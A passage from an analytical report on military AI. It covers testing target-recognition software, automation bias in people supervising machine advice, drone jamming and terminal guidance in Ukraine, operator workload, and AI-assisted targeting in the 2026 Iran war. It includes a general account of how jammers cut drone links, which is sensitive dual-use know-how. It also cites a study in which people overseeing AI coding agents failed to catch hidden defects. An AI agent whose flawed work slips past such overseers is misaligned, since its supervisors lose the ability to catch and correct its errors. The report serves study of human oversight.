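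The developers must not know the test conditions in advance. If they train the software to decline dark images, success at dusk shows only that it can handle a condition it was trained for. The testers should include angles, weather and vehicles that were absent from the training data, and use real images as well as simulated ones. They should set every threshold before the test and report the results for each condition separately, including how often the system was wrong when its score was above 0.90.

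Testers also need enough images. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 independent images right in a row, so 300 correct answers are only fair evidence that the error rate is below 1%. To support a claim of one error in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row. Consecutive frames of one video are not independent, because they show almost the same scene. A National Academies study for the US Air Force concludes that how much testing is enough depends as much on the people who will use a system as on its developers. For example, a rescue team might accept an error rate that would be too high for a weapon.

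Some limits can be applied without relying on the classifier. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest having the aircraft measure ambient light, so that the operator knows when it is too dark for the detector. A similar rule could stop a drone from identifying vehicles from angles its developers had not tested. Such rules are cheap and easy to check, but they cover only the conditions that someone anticipated.

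A weapon also needs testing by people who are trying to defeat it. They should have nets, paint, decoys, a copy of the software, and time to try again after each failure. They would look for cases in which the system gives a confident wrong answer instead of reporting that it cannot tell. If they find one, the developers can retrain the software, but the testers should then use new tricks, because repeating the old ones would show only that the software had learned them.

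## Whether people who supervise machines catch their errors

An army that cannot remove every error from its software may rely on a person to catch the rest. People who argue for keeping a person in the loop assume that she will form her own view and act on it when the software is wrong. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. They also need to count how often people reject good advice, because an operator who rejected all advice would catch every error but lose the benefit of the software.

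### How an operator misses an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what it fails to report. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, from errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine gave no alert. If a drone's software labels a school bus as a missile launcher, and the operator looks at the picture, accepts the label and fails to stop the attack, that is an error of commission. Missing a real launcher because the software overlooked it and she did not search for one herself would be an error of omission.

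A supervisor may also miss a machine's errors because she has stopped watching it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring a machine less often than the task requires, so that failures go unnoticed. Researchers have observed it in experts as well as novices, and it is more likely when the machine is highly reliable. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats, in which automatic cues did not improve detection while participants were alert. Detection with the cues did not decline as participants tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

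A third possibility is that she looked at the bus and doubted the label, but did not know which munition was about to attack it or how long she had to intervene. In that case, she had lost situational awareness, an accurate picture of what the machine is doing and what is happening around it. The crew of Air France Flight 447 also lost situational awareness and did not realize that the aircraft had stalled.

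People who supervise machines can miss errors even when they work hard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote software. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

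These failures need different remedies. A louder alarm might help an operator who has stopped watching, but not one who is looking straight at the bus and believes the label.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or ally symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, which contradicted theirs at random half the time. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

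When the robot contradicted them, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in the second did so 67.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted somebody who was right. The 41.3% in the second experiment was much closer to the 35% or so that participants would have scored by always giving way than to the 65% or so they would have kept by ignoring the robot.

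The robot's appearance mattered little. Even a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box led people to change 65.1% of the identifications it contradicted.

The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right in earlier trials. In the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves. It is sensible to accept a second opinion if you are unsure of your memory and think the adviser is more capable, so their main mistake was believing that the robot was more capable. They also could not look again for evidence, as a military analyst often can. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real targeting procedures, and they did not test soldiers. Their experiments are good evidence that a person may add nothing to the machine's judgment when she has weak evidence of her own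 and no record of the machine's past errors.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to examine the wings and tail, parts of which were hidden. They could change their answer after receiving advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random.

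AI advice had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more before further training makes them careful.

These figures count changes for the better as well as for the worse. The participants also identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly in practice rounds without time pressure, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to stick with their first answers.

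Kahn and colleagues gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After allowing for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of changing their answer to follow wrong AI advice on the easier aircraft, against 18.2% for the public. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

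Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, about as many as they would have completed with AI advice in all the easier rounds (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). It therefore seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's own correct answer, leaving nothing to change. The rates for wrong advice, 8.3% and 18.2%, may understate how often it led people to abandon right answers, because they may include trials in which the advice repeated a mistake the person had already made.

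The result is still encouraging for armed forces, but it does not prove that training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered for the survey, took it three years after the public did, and scored 77% during practice, compared with 52% for the public. The experiment also did not test errors of omission.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, gives a similar impression. Some participants received advice from a robot and others from a person. None of those advised by the robot mentioned following its advice blindly, and some said they did not trust a computer's morals. People do not always know how much advice has influenced them, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a count of their decisions.

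### Doctors with wrong advice

Few experiments have tested experienced military operators, so much of the evidence about experts comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 breast X-rays and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

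Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy in reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did their usual kind of work. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the answer and a reason to finish quickly.

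A low rate of harm may also be due more to the software's accuracy than to its supervisor. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of AI assistance for pathologists in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those, the pathologist became less accurate by adopting the model's error. These 12 cases are 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the model was wrong.

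In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

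In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. Physicians kept their answers in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The sample is small and the cases were written questions, but the results suggest that apparent evidence for a wrong answer can be more persuasive than the answer alone.

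### Whether the pair beats its better half

Chanda and colleagues compared physicians with and without help, but a commander deciding whether to add a human reviewer also needs to know how the software would perform alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

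Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combinations did better than either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, people and an AI working together were more accurate than the AI alone at one task and less accurate at another. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the software. The same may be true of operators, in which case those who most need a machine's help will be the worst at noticing its errors.

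This complicates human control, because armed forces will want software for the tasks it does better than people. But they may not know whether the software or the operator will do better in new conditions. A detector might outperform an operator in its trial but do worse than her at dusk. Vaccaro and colleagues also measured performance on typical cases, whereas an army may want a person mainly to prevent rare disasters, or because she has the authority to decide.

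The experiments' results varied widely, and the latest appeared in June 2023. More capable models have not clearly removed the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors with AI advice made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

### One hundred proposed targets

Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets two through, and one who catches 30% lets seven through. If either also rejects 10% of the correct proposals, the force loses nine valid targets.

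| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 2 | 9 | 2% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 7 | 9 | 8% |
| Rejects 10 targets at random | 9 | 9 | 10% |

The last reviewer approves 90 targets, the same number a perfect reviewer would approve, so an approval rate does not show whether anyone is checking properly. To measure this, testers have to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds.

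*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts could find errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, someone reviewing 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, would approve about five or six of the wrong ones and reject nine of the valid ones. Rating videos is very different from choosing targets, but the result shows that even experts can miss more than half of a system's errors.

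Whether the weaker reviewer in the table is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If striking a civilian vehicle is four times as bad as losing a valid target, she prevents 12 units of harm by stopping three wrong strikes and causes nine by losing nine valid targets, so her review is only just worthwhile. The reviewer who catches 80% prevents 32 units and also causes nine.

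If better software gets only one target in 100 wrong, even the stronger reviewer prevents an average of just 0.8 wrong strikes and rejects 9.9 valid targets. At a ratio of 4:1, preventing those strikes saves 3.2 units, so her review now does more harm than good. At 20:1 it saves 16 units and remains worthwhile, but only if she still catches 80% of the errors. People tend to watch a reliable machine less closely. These sums treat a rejected target as lost, but commanders can reduce that loss by having someone else examine it again.

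### Patriot, Vincennes and Petrov

In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn write that an error in an automated aid set off the accidents, and that the units' usual practice of relying on the automated settings contributed. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

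The crew of the USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake in July 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a weaker claim. It found that Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's steady climb and civilian transponder code, while members of the crew reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. They misread largely correct data under stress, after deciding that they faced an attack.

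An order to trust the machine less might have stopped the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado, but it would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes. Both crews needed to check the warning against other evidence, and neither did so well enough in the time available.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews, he said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

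Petrov showed the kind of judgement that defenders of human control have in mind. The satellites detected what looked like launches, and he considered whether an American attack would begin that way. But he said he was far from certain, and another officer with the same information might have reported the warning as genuine.

These cases show that people can accept a wrong classification, misread correct data, or reject a false warning, but not how often each happens. People remember them because they ended in disaster or came close to it, and nobody keeps a similar record of the days when a crew checked a warning properly and nothing happened. Each case also had several causes, so it is hard to tell whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome.

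### Remedies and how well they worked

Warning people that the software can be wrong seems to do little to help them catch its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether images contained more dark or light cells, with AI advice that was wrong for one type of image. On those images, warned participants made errors 32% of the time and unwarned participants 35% of the time. Participants without AI assistance were wrong only 4% of the time.

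Practice with a machine that sometimes fails is more promising. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Armed forces could plant wrong targets in exercises to give operators practice at rejecting bad recommendations and to measure how often they catch them. Airport X-ray systems similarly insert images of weapons into luggage scans. However, catch rates in combat may differ from those measured in exercises.

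Showing people how confident the machine is has had mixed results. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the software was less confident, these students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so there was no overall gain. In an earlier study, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias with such a display, but many began rejecting all low-confidence advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit on average from showing confidence or explanations.

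A confidence display also depends on the software's score matching how often the software is right. The Air Force's overconfident missile detector would have misled an operator who relied on its score.

Tatasciore and colleagues had more success with showing students how the software reached its recommendation. When the students could see which factors it had considered and how these affected each plan, they decided faster and more accurately. In two earlier studies by members of the same group, however, most of the improvement came from accepting correct advice rather than rejecting wrong advice, and another group found that such information made people worse at telling the two apart. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people decided faster and more accurately when they had a recommendation, but seemed to examine the supporting information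 less closely. Chanda and colleagues' study of physicians shows the danger of an explanation that makes a wrong answer look well supported.

If people record their own assessment before they see the machine's, the machine cannot influence that initial assessment. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more carefully reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring a period of thought before the machine's advice appears, or showing the advice only on request.

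Participants in the drone-strike, aircraft and dermatology experiments all recorded an answer before seeing the machine's advice, but many still abandoned right answers. None of those experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much answering first helped. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

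Even people who notice an error may not act on it. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised errors planted in the AI's output, but they changed their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases where the output was correct.

An organisation can make better use of the first answer by stopping to consult someone else whenever the person and the machine disagree. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physician was right and the system was wrong in 48 cases, and in 17 of these the physician switched to the system's answer. Sending every disagreement to a second physician would have caught all 48 before anyone changed an answer. It would also have sent on the 171 cases in which the physician was wrong and the system was right, so at least 219 of the 736 answers, or 30%, would have needed a second opinion. The rule would not help when the person and the machine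 made the same mistake. A headquarters planning tomorrow's strikes would have time for that many second opinions, but a ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile would not.

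## Whether people can stay in control when links fail and vehicles multiply

Getting a second opinion on a doubtful target takes time and, if the target is seen through a drone's camera, a working radio link. An enemy can cut the link, and when drones far outnumber operators, each drone gets little of an operator's time. Supporters of autonomous weapons therefore raise a practical objection that even if people judge better than machines, they may be out of reach or too busy when a decision is needed.

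### How a jammer cuts the link

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers with a hand controller while watching video from the drone's camera. One radio link carries the video to her and another carries her commands to the drone. Many drones also receive satellite signals that give their position. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies as these signals, so a receiver can no longer pick them out. Noise at the drone blocks the pilot's commands, though she may still have a picture. To cut the video, the noise has to reach the pilot's receiver, and she may then still be able to steer the drone, but without a picture.

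A jammer beside the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the strength. Suppose the pilot is 10 km from the target, and the command link fails once the jammer's noise at the drone is stronger than her signal. A jammer as powerful as her transmitter cuts the link 5 km from the target. One with a sixteenth of the power cuts it at 2 km, where the drone is four times as far from her as from the jammer. Real links often do better because they can hop between frequencies or pass through a relay drone, though hills can make them worse. The link is still most likely to fail near the target, where the pilot would first see it clearly.

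### Three ways around jamming

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass fibre as it flies. The fibre carries video and commands as light, which radio noise cannot disturb. The pilot keeps every decision, including whether to turn away at the last second. However, the spool adds weight, the drone can fly no farther than the fibre reaches, and the fibre can snag or break.

Camera navigation replaces the satellite signals. The software compares the ground below with stored images and calculates the drone's position where enough features match. Between matches, it can estimate movement from how the ground shifts between frames, but the errors add up. An error of 1% would put the drone 200 metres off after 20 km. Snow and open water have few features to match. People still decide where to send the drone, and if the target is a bridge, they choose the target at the same time. If the target is whatever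 lorry happens to be on the bridge, somebody has to choose it once the drone arrives, but camera navigation does not restore the pilot's view.

Terminal guidance removes the need for a link over the last stretch of a flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The pilot flew the drone by hand and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The system can take over for the last 500 metres.

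| Method | What it gets around | What people still decide | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Jamming of video and commands | Everything, up to impact | Range and freedom of movement |
| Camera navigation | Jamming of satellite signals | The destination, and the target if it stays in one place | Any choice on arrival, unless a link still works |
| Terminal guidance | Loss of the link after lock-on | The target | The power to abort, if the link has gone |

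At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, and without a link nobody can call off the attack in that time. The period grows as software improves and recognises targets from farther away. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that target recognition once worked from about 300 metres but had reached an average of 1 km in combat and 2 km in the best conditions. At the same speed, a drone takes 72 seconds to fly 2 km.

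A longer lock-on range also helps keep a person in control, because the pilot can choose the target before the jammer cuts her off. In the example above, the weak jammer cuts the link at 2 km, the distance at which she could lock on in ideal conditions. The stronger one cuts it at 5 km, before she has chosen a target. Camera navigation could carry the drone the remaining distance, but its software would then have to pick the target or give up the attack. Terminal guidance therefore leaves the choice of target to a person only if that person can see the target before the link fails.

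### What forces in Ukraine were using by late 2026

By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone, according to NPR. A person still usually chose the target. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, that pilots still flew the drones to the target area by hand and that neural networks steered the last part of the flight. In March, *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), from the Kyiv-based KSE Institute, described military AI as still mainly human-in-the-loop.

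Terminal guidance has also spread to larger drones. The newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes drones with a range of 30 to 200 km that resist jamming because they home in on their targets partly by themselves. It cites analysts' assessment that drones in this range class made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. This is good evidence that the drones are in use, but we can't calculate their hit rate without knowing how many were launched.

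The evidence is weaker for attacks deep inside Russia. In *Бьют на 2000 километров*, from Ukraine's Channel 24, the aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap said he believed that all Ukrainian long-range drones now carried AI. He inferred this partly from the difficulty of keeping a link over Russia, where the satellite internet service Starlink does not work. But a drone can reach a fixed target by following stored coordinates, so the lack of a link does not show that it carries AI.

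Ukraine's drones do not all steer themselves. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, a specialist said the use of drones with some autonomy had grown tenfold in half a year, citing Brave1, the government's defence technology programme. He gave no starting number, and if it was small, these drones may still be a small share of the total.

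An attack without soldiers on the battlefield may still involve a great deal of human control. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. According to CSIS, people operated the machines manually from a distance.

### Claimed hit rates

The most quoted figures come from a CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and its summary mentions no independent check of these figures. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) repeated the study's related claim that one or two drones could do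 the work of eight or nine, but it was reporting on the same study and so doesn't confirm the claim independently.

The claims are only roughly consistent. At a hit rate of 10–20%, an army needs five to ten drones per hit on average, and at 70–80% it needs fewer than two. That agrees with the claim about drones per target. But CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, which holds if the starting rate was 20%; from 10%, it would be seven or eight times. CSIS says the forces count a strike as a hit if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so the higher rate does not mean pinpoint accuracy.

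The Fourth Law claims that its module makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target, but Defense One (2026), which reports the claim, mentions no outside test. A fair test would randomly give the same crews drones with and without the module and count every launch, including those where the drone never reached the target area. Without such a test, more skilled crews or easier targets might explain part of the improvement.

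A general improvement is still plausible, because the module takes over at the point where jamming tends to defeat a pilot. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Michael Horowitz, a former US defence official, also cites greater autonomy against jamming as one of the innovations behind Ukraine's recent gains. But even a reliable hit rate would measure only how often a drone reached the object somebody chose, including when they chose the wrong one.

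### The drone at the petrol station

The specialist interviewed by LB.ua also described a recent attack in which a Russian Molniya drone struck a person at a petrol station. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer, which, according to an editorial note in the interview, held images of the area and code listing the types of target the drone could recognise and attack. The specialist said experts had concluded that the drone decided to strike on its own.

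If so, it was an autonomous weapon. But the account is second-hand, and the drone's equipment does not prove it. A drone with terminal guidance may also carry a list of objects it can recognise, so that it can lock on when a pilot selects one. Investigators would need to know whether the drone had a working video link, what its settings were, and whether its records showed a pilot's command. The specialist also said, without offering evidence, that Russian developers had trained such drones to hit any moving object, which could explain why this one hit somebody at a petrol station.

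His point about the incentive was stronger. If the computer on board makes every decision, there is no link to jam, and the other side has to shoot the drone down or deceive it. Jamming therefore gives both armies a reason to let drones choose their own targets, whether or not the petrol station drone did so.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The same pressure arises with a perfect link if there are too many drones. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, provide a way to estimate the limit. They define neglect time as the time a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. If *N* is the neglect time and *I* is the time each intervention takes, the number of robots one person can operate is

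*N* / *I* + 1.

Suppose a patrol drone can fly for 90 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of an operator's help. During those 90 seconds, the operator can help three other drones for 30 seconds each before returning to the first, so she can manage four in total.

This assumes that she moves instantly to whichever drone needs her. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that drones may need help at the same moment, and that an operator may fail to notice that one is in trouble. Cummings and her colleagues therefore added waiting time, *W*, to the time each intervention takes:

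*N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1.

With a 15-second wait before each intervention, the answer is 90/45 + 1, or three drones instead of four.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured such delays in a simulation. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones attacking air defences. The software's help ranged from providing a table of times to arming and firing the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, and queues caused 35 seconds. Including the delays reduced the number of drones the formula allowed by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

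The fall was 36% even in the version that fired by itself. Operators will not intervene if they haven't noticed that a drone is in trouble, even when the design requires few interventions. In another version, the software warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Some operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, but the experiment shows why a formula that leaves out delays is too optimistic.

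Even the corrected formula gives an upper limit rather than a sensible workload. In the first example, four drones would occupy the operator all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep her busy 75% of the time, so a cautious commander would give her two. The formula also treats the vehicles as identical and independent. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they report is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

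An army can raise the number of drones per operator by lengthening the neglect time, with drones built to cope alone for longer, or by shortening each intervention. Cutting the intervention from 30 seconds to 10 raises the limit from four drones to ten. A better control panel might save that time without any drawback when the operator is correcting a route, but when the operator is approving an attack, a shorter intervention leaves less time to think.

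It is better to automate the flying and have the operator make only the attack decisions. If each drone flies itself for 27 minutes between attack decisions and each decision takes three minutes, the formula gives ten drones per operator. But targets do not appear at regular intervals. If a convoy appears and five drones find targets at once, the last drone waits 12 minutes while the operator deals with the others, and the lorries may have gone by then. The commander can accept that loss, assign more operators at busy times, or let the software fire, which is the only option that takes the decision away from people.

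RBC-Ukraine reported in November 2026 that operators in Ukraine were increasingly assigning tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each by hand, though manufacturers expected a person to still make the decision to strike.

### Why more autonomy can require more people

Having one pilot supervise several drones may not save staff overall, because pilots are only part of the workforce. *The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) argues that systems meant to reduce the need for operators end up requiring more support staff, because people must maintain the aircraft and study the video. The article gives no staffing counts, but the Defense Science Board's figure of 170 people for one combat air patrol fits its argument.

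Suppose that four drones each need one pilot and two video analysts, or 12 people in all. If one pilot can fly all four, the number of pilots falls by three-quarters, but the total falls by only 25%, to nine. If the commander instead keeps all four pilots and has them fly 16 drones, the force needs 32 analysts and 36 people in total. That is three times as many people as before, even though the number per drone has fallen from 3 to 2.25.

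Unmanned vessels also break down. In Seapower's *Analyst*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said the US Navy had expected some to operate for months but found that they needed repairs and fuel after about a week. Some might need people aboard all the time.

The paradox is only a tendency, because software can take over the analysts' work too. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes software that the US armed forces use to combine intelligence and plan strikes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using it reportedly matched the performance of a team from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000. The assessment that CSIS quotes does not compare how many mistakes the two teams made, and 20 people can process as many targets as 2,000 once did without being able to examine each as closely.

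### A thousand targets in one day

The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) carries a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the software, which included Anthropic's AI model Claude. *How US military used AI to attack Iran* (India TV, 2026) cites the Post as reporting that AI had helped to "identify and strike" nearly 1,000 targets. *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* (The Decoder) gives a narrower version of the Post's account, in which the system suggested "hundreds of targets", gave their coordinates and ranked them. The 1,000 figure is therefore the number of targets struck, and AI may have proposed far fewer.

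One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Giving each target ten minutes would take seven people working around the clock, or 21 in eight-hour shifts, which is a small number for an organisation the size of the US military. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 342 a day. Reviewing 342 a day at ten minutes each would take only two or three people working around the clock.

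These figures show only what a review would require. Actual review times are unknown, so the figures can't establish whether the reviews were hurried. Officers may have examined many of the targets weeks before the war, and several people may have checked the same one. If any reviews were hurried, the figures rule out a shortage of people as an excuse.

Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. According to CSIS, its computer-vision software draws a yellow box around a possible target, analysts are responsible for checking the label, and a user compares the available weapons and orders the strike. CSIS believes this speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that officers "supposedly" review every target, and reports fears that approval could become a formality. In March, Defense One (2026)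 warned that the push to deploy AI faster could overwhelm planners' ability to validate the data. None of the three sources gives a measurement that would settle the matter.

In the worst known case, more time for review would not have been enough by itself. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary US military assessment found that intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Klare also writes that the site had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but that AI's role in the strike remained unclear. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A reviewer with ten minutes and the same map could have approved the target, whether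 a person or an AI had proposed it. To catch the error, the reviewer would have needed a recent photograph or someone who knew the town.

### Which decisions survive a lost link

A missile that flies to fixed coordinates needs no link after launch, so jamming cannot affect the choice of target. A headquarters can spend as long on that choice as the situation allows, but the decision can still go out of date during the flight.

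A drone that hunts for moving vehicles is more exposed to a lost link. Suppose a commander sends one to attack military lorries on a stretch of road. The drone stores the type of target, the area and the time limit she chose, and keeps them if the link fails. If the operator locks on to a lorry before then, the drone keeps that target too. But once the link fails, the commander can no longer call off the attack.

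If the link fails before the operator locks on, no person has chosen a target, and what the drone does next depends on its standing instructions. If those instructions are to attack the best match it can find, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon for the rest of its flight, even if its operator was choosing every target an hour earlier. A force that describes its drones as having a human in the loop should therefore also have to say what the drones do when they lose contact.

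Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions and Ukraine refused to, because machines decide in microseconds and human control can take minutes or longer. This is a serious argument where a delay would let an incoming missile through. When the target is a lorry, an army can more easily accept the consequences of insisting on a human choice. If 30% of drones lose contact before lock-on and have to abandon the attack, an army needs about 143 launches to make 100 attacks. At $1,000 each, the higher of two prices that LB.ua's specialist gives for a cheap drone, the extra 43 would cost $43,000 if every failed drone were lost. Some lorries would also escape. Heavier jamming raises the cost, and if 90% of the drones lost contact, 100 attacks would take 1,000 launches. Few armies at war would accept that for long if their software could find the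 lorries by itself, so whether people keep choosing the targets will depend partly on cables, relays and longer lock-on ranges that let the operator see the lorry in time.

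## What the laws of war ask of people, and who answers for errors

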